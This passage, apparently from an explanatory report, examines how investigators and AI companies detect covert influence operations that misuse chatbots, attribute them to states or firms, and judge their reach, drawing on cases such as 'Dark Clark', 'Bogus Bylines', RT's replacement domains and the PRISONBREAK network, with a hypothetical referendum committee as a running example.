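ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi. The report covered the first five themes and omitted the sixth.

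According to the status report, the campaign had launched a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October. The accounts' creation dates clustered around the same time. In November, a more idiomatic Japanese version of the phrase appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video.

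The hashtag is strong evidence that the campaign went ahead, because it was rare and OpenAI learned of it from a private document before finding it in public, on roughly the right date. None of the posts appears to have come from OpenAI's models, although one Pixiv user had labelled four of five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated.

The user's other status reports described many more actions against Chinese dissidents, and OpenAI could check some of them better than others.

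| The user's claim | What OpenAI found | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Voice of America had reported fake obituaries in 2023, and an X account calling itself a "funeral committee" posted one that August | Whether the user's colleagues ran that account |
| Operators opened fake accounts in dissidents' names on Bluesky | Five accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all opened on 5 December 2024 | Who opened them |
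| Thousands of abuse reports led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | X had restricted the account by late November 2025 | Whether anyone sent the reports, and whether they were the cause |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No public trace to search for | Whether it happened |

The account's restriction is real, but it is weak evidence for the user's claim, because X restricts accounts for many reasons and the user could have noticed the restriction and taken credit for it. The five Bluesky accounts are better evidence, because independent impersonators would be unlikely to choose the same day.

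### When the chatbot did little of the work

Later reports rely less on matching text. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and generated comments and pictures blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Their posts on X linked to genuine news stories. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports on how to keep fake Facebook accounts alive, for example by posting about daily life and keeping backup accounts. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The comments alone would have given an outsider hardly any reason to conclude this.

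The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons about American trade policy, with instructions to depict Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected it to other X accounts whose supposed owners complained that ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of these accounts seems to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI based the connection on their behaviour. They repeatedly amplified the tariff accounts, and once members of both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it had opened in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

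An outside analyst would use the same kind of evidence, and it has the same weaknesses when OpenAI uses it. OpenAI was also judging accounts that attacked the company. It called their claims entirely false and may well be right, but this link deserves less weight than a paragraph found word for word on X.

In August 2026, OpenAI published its findings on the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body. ChatGPT had written none of the articles on the institute's website, but promotional posts it had written led the investigators to them. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled (94%) were copied. It didn't explain how it chose the sample, but if it chose at random, the share of copied articles across the whole site was probably between about 82% and 98%.

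The investigators also found traces unrelated to AI. One article called Germany's former government, known as the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours, the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so a machine had probably translated the article from a Slavic original. OpenAI also noticed signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

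The October 2026 report on "false front" operations has two cases. OpenAI named the first "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a persona through which Russian operators apparently ran the Social Research Center in Latin America. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by staff the operators paid. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material, though Antoniuk reports that they generated some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

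The operators said they emailed schools in Peru in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's education authority. The message told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose followers killed many Poles. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

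The second case, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. It also found batches of social media comments, which got little response. The articles are the stronger evidence of AI's usefulness because real editors accepted some of them, though nobody can compare them with a batch that a human polished.

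### Reports to the boss

Operators write about their own success for people who decide their pay, budget or next contract. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) described Chinese propagandists who had ChatGPT draft performance reviews and another Chinese operation that used it for marketing material.

The "Dark Clark" operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

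An operator's claim of success is weak evidence that the operation succeeded. Suppose that one operation in five succeeds, and that successful operators report success 95% of the time and unsuccessful ones 80% of the time. Out of 100 operations, 19 would report a real success and 64 a false one. A report of success would then raise the probability of success only from 20% to about 23%.

The same documents can still be strong evidence on other points. An operator has little reason to invent the name of a hashtag or the date a campaign started, because the boss could check them, and so can an investigator. Admissions of failure are also more believable than boasts. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The user also noted that platforms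 had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the Takaichi campaign within days. OpenAI searched the remaining content and found no video with more than four views and no Pixiv meme with more than 108.

False claims of credit can also make it harder to tell who ran an operation. Lautman reports that the "Dark Clark" operators claimed responsibility for a fabricated story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had already linked the story to a Russian organisation called Politology. The operators may have belonged to Politology or falsely claimed its work as their own.

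Suppose the marketing firm's former employee also has a progress report in which the firm tells its client that the *Courier* "reached 390,000 islanders". Only 410,000 people voted, so the figure would imply that nearly every voter saw the site. The committee should ignore that figure and check whether the report's appendix lists the firm's accounts. If it does, the committee could compare them with the 300 that the platform removed.

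### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which describes reach by where the material travelled, without relying on information from the operators. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020 while working at Graphika and later became OpenAI's principal investigator for such cases.

| Category | What has to happen | OpenAI cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" |
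| 2 | It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation, or spreads to new communities on one platform | The comments in "Bogus Bylines" |
| 3 | It spreads to several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" (top end), International Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside the platforms carry it | "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" (both low end), the articles in "Bogus Bylines" |
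| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of these cases |

The Peruvian stories probably account for much of "Dark Clark"'s Category 5 rating. News coverage alone would justify Category 4, but a member of the European Parliament also reacted. Antoniuk reports that some of the operation's other false claims spread far enough to provoke fact-checks and official denials. The operators also reported that some schools had held the events and sent back photographs. That might count as concrete action and justify Category 6, but the evidence comes from the operators.

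A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. The Facebook pages of "Trolling Stone" had a few hundred followers and their posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, yet the operation reached Category 4 because regional Argentine news sites published some of its articles. A "Fish Food" tweet got over 150,000 views, but that operation stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content. The scale measures how many barriers the material crossed, which helps in deciding how urgently to respond, but investigators need other data to find out how many voters saw it.

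The rating also doesn't measure whether people believed the material, and it can rise when they don't. If a minister publicly denounces a forgery, more people hear of it and the operation may move up a category.

A rating also doesn't measure what AI contributed. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), OpenAI reported that the operations had not significantly increased their audience by using its services. None of the five operations in that first report scored above 2, according to *OpenAI and Meta Push Back Against Covert Influence Ops*. The move from 2 to 5 doesn't show that AI became more powerful, because the "Dark Clark" operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work, and people can forge an email to a school without a language model.

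After exposing 30 operations, OpenAI observed that those placing material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those depending on fake accounts. This is plausible, but if OpenAI judged reach by the Breakout Scale, the finding is partly true by definition, because getting into the news puts an operation in Category 4.

The *Courier* would be hard to grade. The committee knows of one website, one platform and 310,000 views, many of which might have come from real islanders. That would suggest Category 2 or 3. The rating would rise to 4 if an island newspaper had quoted a *Courier* story, and to 5 if the leader of the No campaign had shared one. An operation could reach either of those ratings without changing any votes, so the committee should report the rating together with the facts behind it.

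### What other companies disclose

Anthropic sees much the same things as OpenAI, but its early reports gave outsiders less to check. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, from spring 2025, describes a commercial operator that sold "influence as a service". The operator used Claude to manage more than 100 personas on X and Facebook and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a real user's post. It ran at least four campaigns for clients in different countries. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, though no post went viral. Anthropic did not name the clients or the accounts.

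OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) tied the operation that Anthropic had exposed to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had reported in October 2024. This suggests that the operator moved from one company's model to another's, or used both at once. Either way, each company had seen only part of the work. Anthropic's 2026 report is more specific about its cases and includes the Sputnik Africa post that exactly matched Claude's text.

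Google publishes less about individual cases. Its Threat Intelligence Group reported in January 2025 that Iranian users accounted for three-quarters of the Gemini use it had linked to influence operations, but didn't give the total. In a February 2026 update, it described propagandists who asked Gemini for articles and images. It hadn't found the results in public, so the update can't show that any of the material reached an audience. A separate Google bulletin lists how many YouTube channels the company has closed for coordinated influence, usually with a sentence or two about each operation.

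Microsoft mainly tracks operations from the outside and names the groups behind them; Storm-1516 is its label. In its October 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, it counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than double the count for July 2024. Without a list of the instances, nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of the increase came from better detection.

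Meta can see how an operation distributes its content. When it removed a Romanian network in early 2025, it reported 658 Facebook accounts, about 18,300 followers and about $177,000 in advertising spending. These figures give some indication of exposure, which AI companies can rarely measure. Meta used to publish such reports every quarter, but the title of its 2026 report refers to a half-year. It still doesn't publish the removed posts, so readers can't study them.

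Companies sometimes share information about operations. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell" after a tip from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that carried the articles. OpenAI had the user's instructions, while Meta had information about the pages' administrators and followers.

### Can outsiders check any of it?

Companies can publish only the operations they catch, and they choose which of those to report, so published cases may not be representative. Suppose half of 100 operations are careless and half are careful, and a company catches 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. If it published every case it caught, 30 would be careless and 5 careful. A reader who took these cases as representative would conclude that 86% of operations are careless, when the true figure is 50%. If careless operations also attract smaller audiences, the published cases would understate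 what influence operations achieve. A company may also prefer to publish cases that suit its interests. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and its June report concerned foreign propaganda against them. This interest may help explain why two campaigns with hardly any audience got their own report, though it doesn't make the findings false.

The companies also publish no raw data. Readers get selected screenshots and paraphrased prompts, and they can't look for chats that contradict the companies' conclusions.

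Even an honest company sees only the use of its own models. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes operators, probably from a marketing company, who used other companies' tools to make videos. The Chinese user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm these experiments. Both are open-weight models, which operators can run without leaving logs at any company. So if no company has reported an operation, that is very weak evidence that its operators worked without AI.

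The best reply to these objections is that the public half of every match can be checked. Anyone can look up a quoted tweet, check its date and see who posted it. OpenAI did not name the outlets in "Bogus Bylines", but NPR identified some of them. One was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where users post without staff review. NPR's check improved on OpenAI's account by weakening the impression that editors had accepted all of the articles. Linvill's search for "capacityauction" was also a partial check on the June report, because OpenAI had listed the same hashtag among those in the data centre campaign. The posts Linvill found had no engagement, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding of little or none.

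A reader can confirm that six X accounts posted six tweets, but has to take OpenAI's word that one prompt produced them, because the logs are private. OpenAI seems unlikely to have invented the match, since it would gain little and would lose a great deal if an employee exposed it. A reader can therefore reasonably accept a specific match while doubting general claims about what most operators do. Companies could make their claims easier to verify by letting an independent reviewer inspect the logs behind each published match.

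A company's report also gets harder to check against public posts once a platform removes the accounts, so the committee should save every public post the report mentions on the day it reads the report.

Instead of waiting for a report, the committee can also send the 140 *Courier* articles to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large providers and ask them to search for matches. The articles are long enough for exact matching. A company that found a match might share it only with the police, as privacy law could require. If no company found a match, the author might have used an open-weight model, deleted the chats, rewritten the text, or written most of the articles without AI.

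## How do investigators decide who was behind an operation?

If an AI company found the *Courier*'s articles in its logs, it could probably tell the police which account had requested them, but that account might belong to a freelancer who has never met the client. Attribution can mean naming a country, an organisation or a person, and evidence strong enough to name the country may not help investigators name the person.

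In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) used Russian campaigns about Ukraine to test a method for deciding who was behind an operation. The method, called the Information Influence Attribution Framework, sorts evidence into three kinds and adds a legal and ethical check. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications jointly published the work.

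### Sorting the evidence

Technical evidence consists of the traces an operation's tools leave, such as domain records and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, and contextual evidence concerns the content, its timing and who gains from it. Investigators can get each kind from open sources, companies or intelligence agencies.

| | Open sources | Companies' private data | Classified intelligence |
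|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Platforms' internal data | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Posting, sharing and following patterns | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, with intercepts and informants |
| Contextual | Stories, language, political timing, who benefits | The same, with records of earlier takedowns | The same, with secret political assessments |
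| Legal and ethical check | Risk of lawsuits, research ethics, danger to the investigator | Commercial interests, data protection | Strategy towards the suspected country, protection of sources |

Smith and colleagues concluded that a robust attribution needs independent signs from at least two of the three kinds. The referendum committee has signs of all three kinds. Hosting records led it to the marketing firm, the *Courier*'s promoters shared links in bursts, and the shipping company on the leaked invoice stood to lose business from the new port. But the signs have to implicate the same party. The bursts are good evidence that somebody coordinated the accounts, but they aren't evidence that this firm or this client did it.

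Several reports can also rest on one piece of evidence. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) warns that the growth in monitoring has produced duplicate reporting and an inflated sense of scale. If three newspapers name the shipping company based on the same invoice, their reports give the committee only one piece of evidence.

Behavioural evidence can show that a claim did not begin where its publishers say it did. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets reported an invented clash between Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers. The state agency Ria Novosti cited the Telegram channel of a propagandist, Andrey Marochko, but another state agency, Tass, had published the story before Marochko did. Smith and colleagues treat this order of publication as a sign of central coordination, along with identical text that appeared simultaneously on Lenta.ru, Rambler.ru and a regional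 site. The order of publication is the better sign, because Lenta.ru and Rambler belong to the same media group and might share text anyway.

To compare operators' methods, analysts use the DISARM catalogue, which gives a code to each of about 391 behaviours. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Kremlin-linked Telegram channels claimed that Poland was about to annex western Ukraine. Smith and colleagues coded the campaign's forged billboards of a Polish general as deceptively edited images, and its fake BBC video as, among other things, impersonation of a news outlet. Shared codes help investigators in different countries notice when the same combination of methods reappears, but a match is weak evidence of who is responsible, because anyone can copy a method.

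In the legal and ethical check, investigators consider whether naming someone is proportionate and what might follow. If the committee named the shipping company based on one unverified invoice, it could face a libel suit. Investigators also check attributions they take from others, since platforms rarely publish the data behind theirs. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) notes an allegation by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform, about a thousand times the number of active Chinese accounts estimated by the contractor Two Six Technologies. The two figures may count different things, but outsiders would have to take either on trust.

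### Two Russian websites

After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for replacement sites. They began with unfamiliar addresses that RT's social media accounts were promoting, such as actualidad-rt.com. According to Smith and colleagues, the analysts then compared several technical details of each domain with those of known RT sites.

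- Registration dates: many of the domains dated from the weeks after the ban.
- Name servers, the machines that direct browsers to a site: some domains used ns1.rttv.ru, which belongs to RT.
- Analytics IDs, codes in a page that send visitor statistics to the owner's Google account: old and new sites shared them.

The analysts counted a domain as RT's only if at least two technical signs matched. Suppose they had screened 10,000 unrelated domains, and each sign appeared independently on one in fifty of them. About 200 would share a given sign with RT, but only about four would share two given signs.

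That calculation holds only if the signs are independent, and some signs are stronger than others. Registration dates are the weakest, because pranksters and speculators also register lookalike names after a ban. Someone who cloned an RT page might copy its analytics ID along with the rest of the code. The name server is much stronger evidence, because RT's machine has to be set up to answer for the new domain. RT's own accounts also advertised the addresses, which leaves little doubt about who was behind them.

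The other site, fondfbr.ru, belongs to the Foundation for Combating Repression, which the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group, established. Investigators traced to it an invented story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. Its technical signs are these:

- a Russian registrar, REG.RU
- an owner listed only as "Private Person"
- an IP address shared with about 1,700 other sites
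- free certificates from Let's Encrypt, renewed about every 90 days

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that each sign is ordinary, but argue that together they raise confidence that the site is part of a coordinated operation. This argument is much less convincing than the one in the RT case. A customer who buys one cheap Russian hosting package may get all four signs at once, so they could reflect a single decision. The summary table also lists the certificates twice. The attribution rests almost entirely on the public link to Prigozhin, and would be about as strong without the technical signs.

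The committee can run the same kind of search on the *Courier* even though the site is offline. A web archive usually keeps a page's underlying code, so an analytics ID may survive in the 140 saved articles. If the same ID appears on other sites, those may be the marketing firm's other projects, and a client from one of them may be willing to talk.

### How sure, and of what?

Analysts usually attach a confidence level to an attribution. The framework's comparison table gives five bands:

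| Number | Framework's label | Equivalent in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Very low | Almost certainly not true |
| 20–39 | Low | Unlikely |
| 40–59 | Moderate | Roughly even chance |
| 60–79 | High | Likely |
| 80–100 | Very high | Very likely or almost certain |

People easily misread these labels. A claim with a 45% chance of being true is labeled "moderate confidence", although it is more likely false than true. Even Smith and colleagues use the labels inconsistently. Their main worked case labels 80% and above "high", while their table calls that range "very high". They recommend that analysts define each grade explicitly, which matters more than the choice of scale.

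American intelligence agencies use "confidence" differently, to describe how good the evidence is rather than how likely the conclusion is. An analyst could say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. "Moderate confidence" from an American agency therefore doesn't mean a 40–59% likelihood, and journalists can't accurately convert one scale into the other.

Each link in an attribution also needs its own confidence level. Suppose the committee is 90% sure that the marketing firm ran the *Courier*, and 75% sure that, if so, the shipping company paid for it. The chance that both are true is 0.90 × 0.75, or about 68%. Publishing "90% confidence" beside the shipping company's name would overstate the case against it.

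### How much did a government do?

Identifying the country behind an operation doesn't establish what its government did. The security scholar Jason Healey devised a ten-level scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks because he thought policymakers need to know whom to hold responsible more than who carried out the attack. The two lowest levels cover governments that forbid such attacks but can't fully prevent them, and the other eight run from "ignored" to "integrated". Smith and colleagues adapt the scale to influence operations.

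| Rung | What the government does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the operation and chooses not to act | Signs that officials knew and did nothing |
| Encouraged | Encourages outsiders who run it | Officials repeat or endorse its claims, which match state policy |
| Shaped | Gives outsiders some support | Informal contacts, shared board seats, claims that change with the official line |
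| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Shared information, contracts, technical help |
| Ordered | Has proxies run it on the state's behalf | Proof of command, with substantial money or technical support |
| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without approval | Proof of their role and that nobody authorised it |
| Executed | Runs it with its own staff | Proof of direct control, state staff and resources |
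| Integrated | Runs it with its own staff and proxies together | The same, covering both groups |

Outsiders can collect most of the evidence for "encouraged" and some of it for "shaped". For "coordinated" and above, investigators usually need contracts, messages or payment records.

The project's example shows how tempting it is to overstate a state's role in a campaign. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine from July to December 2023 and identified 86 clusters of messages as pro-Kremlin. In a sample of 50 clusters, several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Another 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments under Ukrainian media posts, using templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the campaign was somewhere between "state-shaped"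 and "state-coordinated".

Russia was very likely involved in some form. But the analysts had picked the 86 clusters partly because the messages matched Kremlin propaganda, so they can't count that match again as evidence of Kremlin involvement. A volunteer who followed Digital Army of Russia could have pasted its templates without any contact with an official. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no evidence of payments or contracts, the sort of evidence their own table requires for "coordinated". The label "shaped" fits what they found, and "coordinated" is a reasonable suspicion.

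### Evidence that arrives late

A search warrant can supply evidence missing from public data. In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced the search of 968 X accounts in a Russian bot farm that used AI to create profiles, many purporting to belong to Americans. It also seized two domains that the operators had used for the accounts' email addresses. According to the department, RT developed the bot farm and Russia's security service, the FSB, operated it. That would put the operation at "executed". The FBI published its reasoning in affidavits, sworn statements that no defence lawyer has tested, but few outside attributions are as detailed. X suspended the remaining accounts, so a researcher who started the next week would have found only the court papers.

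Leaks can reveal even more about how an operation works, though they don't always identify the client. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, and The New York Times reported on them in August 2025. The Record describes Benson as "very skeptical" at first. Vanderbilt archived the pages, and Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, later analysed them too, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). An archive that others can examine is very useful because investigators have to establish that leaked papers are genuine before using them.

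The documents describe a system for producing and spreading propaganda. Benson (2026) notes in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that GoLaxy claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. GoLaxy denies any government affiliation, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), although the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation of direct government control.

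Ohlberg explains that the question is hard to settle because many Chinese firms compete to monitor and steer public opinion, mostly for domestic customers. Several, including GoLaxy, have publicly listed military or security clients, but those clients usually don't publish what they buy. Ohlberg adds that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. The leak is therefore strong evidence of what GoLaxy was building, but weaker evidence that a particular ministry ordered a particular campaign. An invoice naming a ministry would strengthen the case, but nobody has published one.

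### The Evin prison video

Without a warrant or a leak, investigators can sometimes infer who ran an operation from what the operators must have known. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) did this in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a study from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They investigated PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Linvill's team at Clemson had found the first 37 accounts.

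On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. One of the network's accounts mentioned an explosion at 11:52. Another posted an AI-generated video of the strike at 12:05, a minute before the first apparently genuine footage the researchers found on X. At 12:36, the accounts began urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates. Several international news outlets republished the AI-generated video as real.

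The researchers concluded that the operators probably knew about the attack beforehand. They concede that a prepared team without inside knowledge could conceivably have made a short AI video in the 48 minutes after the first strike. But the timing makes foreknowledge more likely, especially since the network also had a professionally edited second video within an hour of the bombing.

They then compared three explanations, checking each piece of evidence against all three.

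| Who ran it | Rating | Main evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's government or a close contractor | High | None that the researchers identified |
| A US agency | Medium-high | Support for a pro-Israeli account, working hours that fit the Middle East |
| Another government | Low | Unlikely to know about the strike in advance |

These ratings measure how well the evidence fits each explanation. They can't be probabilities, because if "high" meant at least 60%, the American explanation could be at most 40% likely, which is too low for "medium-high." The researchers say they can't conclusively attribute the network.

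Some of the evidence that Israel, rather than the United States, ran the network is weak. Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake video, but anyone who had seen it on the news might have done the same. The accounts were busiest between about 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the UTC+3 time zone, which covers Israel in summer but also Moscow, Istanbul and Baghdad. The network's fake BBC Persian clips don't help identify who ran it either, because they would get the same DISARM codes as the fake BBC video about Poland.

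The evidence linking PRISONBREAK to the pro-Israeli account @TelAviv_Tehran comes partly from accounts that sell reposts. The researchers could examine 83 of the accounts that had shared one of @TelAviv_Tehran's posts. Seventy looked like paid amplifiers, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. Two unrelated customers of the same seller would produce the same overlap. The researchers had medium confidence in the link, partly because PRISONBREAK and @TelAviv_Tehran had posted AI videos of the prison within four minutes of each other.

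According to Dawn, a parallel investigation by Israeli newspapers found that Israeli-funded campaigns used fake Persian-speaking personas to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. This makes it more plausible that PRISONBREAK was an Israeli operation, but it doesn't prove that the same people ran it. The email domain that about half of the accounts used to register may settle the question, but outsiders could see only its first letter and length. A court could order X to reveal the rest, much as the FBI could trace the bot farm's domains.

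### False trails

Operators can mislead investigators on purpose, but many false trails come from ordinary business. A VPN replaces a user's IP address with one belonging to the VPN company, so a Dutch address may mean only that the company rents servers in the Netherlands. When a client hires a contractor, the evidence reflects the contractor's time zone, language and hosting bills rather than the client's. The committee's marketing firm is abroad, but that doesn't mean a foreign government, or any foreign client, was behind the *Courier*.

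Bought accounts carry their former owners' histories. The "local nurse" who once posted adverts in another language may have been a spammer's account in a third country before the firm bought it. Opening dates can also mislead investigators. All the PRISONBREAK accounts were opened in 2023 and posted almost nothing until January 2025. Fittarelli and colleagues rightly treat this dormancy as a sign of coordination, but a dealer who opened accounts in bulk and sold them later would leave the same pattern, perhaps with the same email domain. The dates and the domain could then identify the dealer rather than the operator.

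In November 2025, X began to show on each profile the country or region where it believes the account is based, the app store through which the user connects, and how often the username has changed. Within days, users found that some accounts posing as American political supporters were apparently in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. This was useful evidence of deception, but many of the people running those accounts may just have wanted a share of X's advertising revenue. X also warns that travel and VPNs can make the location wrong.

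X's location labels are most informative when two details conflict. The supposed Scottish independence supporters were exposed because they used Iran's app store but connected through Dutch servers. A VPN changes the apparent connection but not necessarily the app store. The labels are less useful to investigators who start late, because they show where X places an account now and disappear when the account is suspended. If the *Courier*'s promoters were on X, the committee would need a copy of the label panel saved before the takedown.

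Language used to be one of the better clues. Russian speakers writing in English often leave out "the" because Russian has no articles. People writing in a foreign language also translate their own idioms word for word. AI translation removes most of these mistakes. Ohlberg notes that Chinese operators have long lacked staff with good foreign-language skills, and that generative AI may ease the shortage.

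Suppose that 40% of articles by Russian-speaking writers contain a certain mistake, compared with 2% of articles by others, and that an investigator initially puts the chance that the writer speaks Russian at 50%. Finding the mistake would raise that chance to 95%. If AI translation cut the share of Russian speakers' articles with the mistake from 40% to 4%, finding it would raise the chance to only 67%. An operator could also ask a model to write English with a Russian speaker's mistakes, so a conspicuous error may be deliberate. Clues that survive translation are more reliable, such as a foreign date format, an odd spelling of a place name or a reference that only readers in another country would understand.

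### Reopening a confidence level

On 30 December 2016, American intelligence agencies completed an assessment of Russia's campaign to influence that year's presidential election. They concluded that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that last judgement, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Governments can revise such confidence levels years after publishing them.

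The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that the "aspired" judgement did not merit high confidence. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the review in May 2025. The agencies' definition of high confidence called for "high-quality information from multiple sources", but the assessment emphasised one secret report. A senior officer said of a key clause in that report that "five people read it five ways", although the reviewers thought the assessment's authors had read it correctly. The assessment also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The reviewers thought the National Security Agency's "moderate" confidence was closer to the standard.

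The process made these problems worse. The CIA's main authors had less than a week to write their draft, and formal coordination with the other agencies took less than two days. Agency heads then insisted on attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia, over the objections of the CIA's own Russia specialists.

The review changed much less than the argument over it suggests. It didn't dispute that Russia ran the campaign, found the evidence for the first two aims strong, and called the overall assessment defensible. The Japan Times reported that the review found no reason to retract the claim about helping Trump, and that Ratcliffe left this out when announcing its release. The reviewers blamed the 2016 mistakes on haste and pressure from agency heads. Readers could fairly ask whether haste and pressure also affected the review, which a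 Trump appointee ordered and received within two months.

The doubt wasn't new. The public version of the assessment had shown the agencies' different confidence levels, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* had examined the debate over them. Later accounts tend to omit these differences. *The Unhidden Hand* (Curlee, 2026), for example, lists all three aims as plain fact. A Florida grand jury has subpoenaed John Brennan, who led the CIA in 2016, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026).

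The CIA reviewers warned that sceptical readers may reject a whole analysis if one judgement looks exaggerated. The committee could reduce that risk by making separate findings about the marketing firm and the shipping company, each with its own evidence and confidence level. If a bank later shows that the invoice is a forgery, the committee would have to withdraw its finding about the shipping company, but the hosting records would still support its finding about the marketing firm.

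## Can anyone show that an operation changed the result?

If the committee can name the marketing firm and the shipping company, it will know who tried to influence the referendum. To show that they succeeded, it has to establish that voters saw the *Courier*'s posts, changed their minds because of them, and voted differently, and that there were enough of these voters to reverse the outcome.

| Step | Data needed | Who might have it |
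|---|---|---|
| Post to view | Which eligible voters had the post on their screens, and how often | The platform |
| View to belief | What those people thought before and after, and how similar people who didn't see the post changed | Survey researchers who started before the campaign |
| Belief to vote | How each person voted, or whether she voted at all | The voters, if they answer truthfully |
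| Votes to result | The net number of votes moved, and the margin | Election officials, for the margin only |

### What a view count counts

A view count measures how often a post appeared on a screen, and it includes views from the operators' own accounts. SDA, a Russian company that runs disinformation campaigns, credited about 86 million views to a false story that Zelenskyy's mother had bought two apartments in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RBC-Ukraine reports that part of that reach came from participants in the network.

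Suppose the platform gave the committee its records for the 40 posts in the screenshots, which show 310,000 views, and the records revealed that fake accounts produced 60,000 of them. The other 250,000 came from 50,000 people, who saw an average of five of the posts each. Only 30,000 of those people voted in the referendum, and 21,000 of them had already decided to vote No. That leaves 9,000 voters whom the posts could have won over, or about three for every 100 of the original 310,000 views. To reverse the result, the *Courier* would have had to change the votes of a third of those 9,000 people.

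Those figures are invented. The screenshots may show only a small fraction of what islanders saw, so the true audience could be much larger.

### Six networks and 592,333 tweets without a like

In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues examined the six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 vote. The networks produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 (84%) got no likes.

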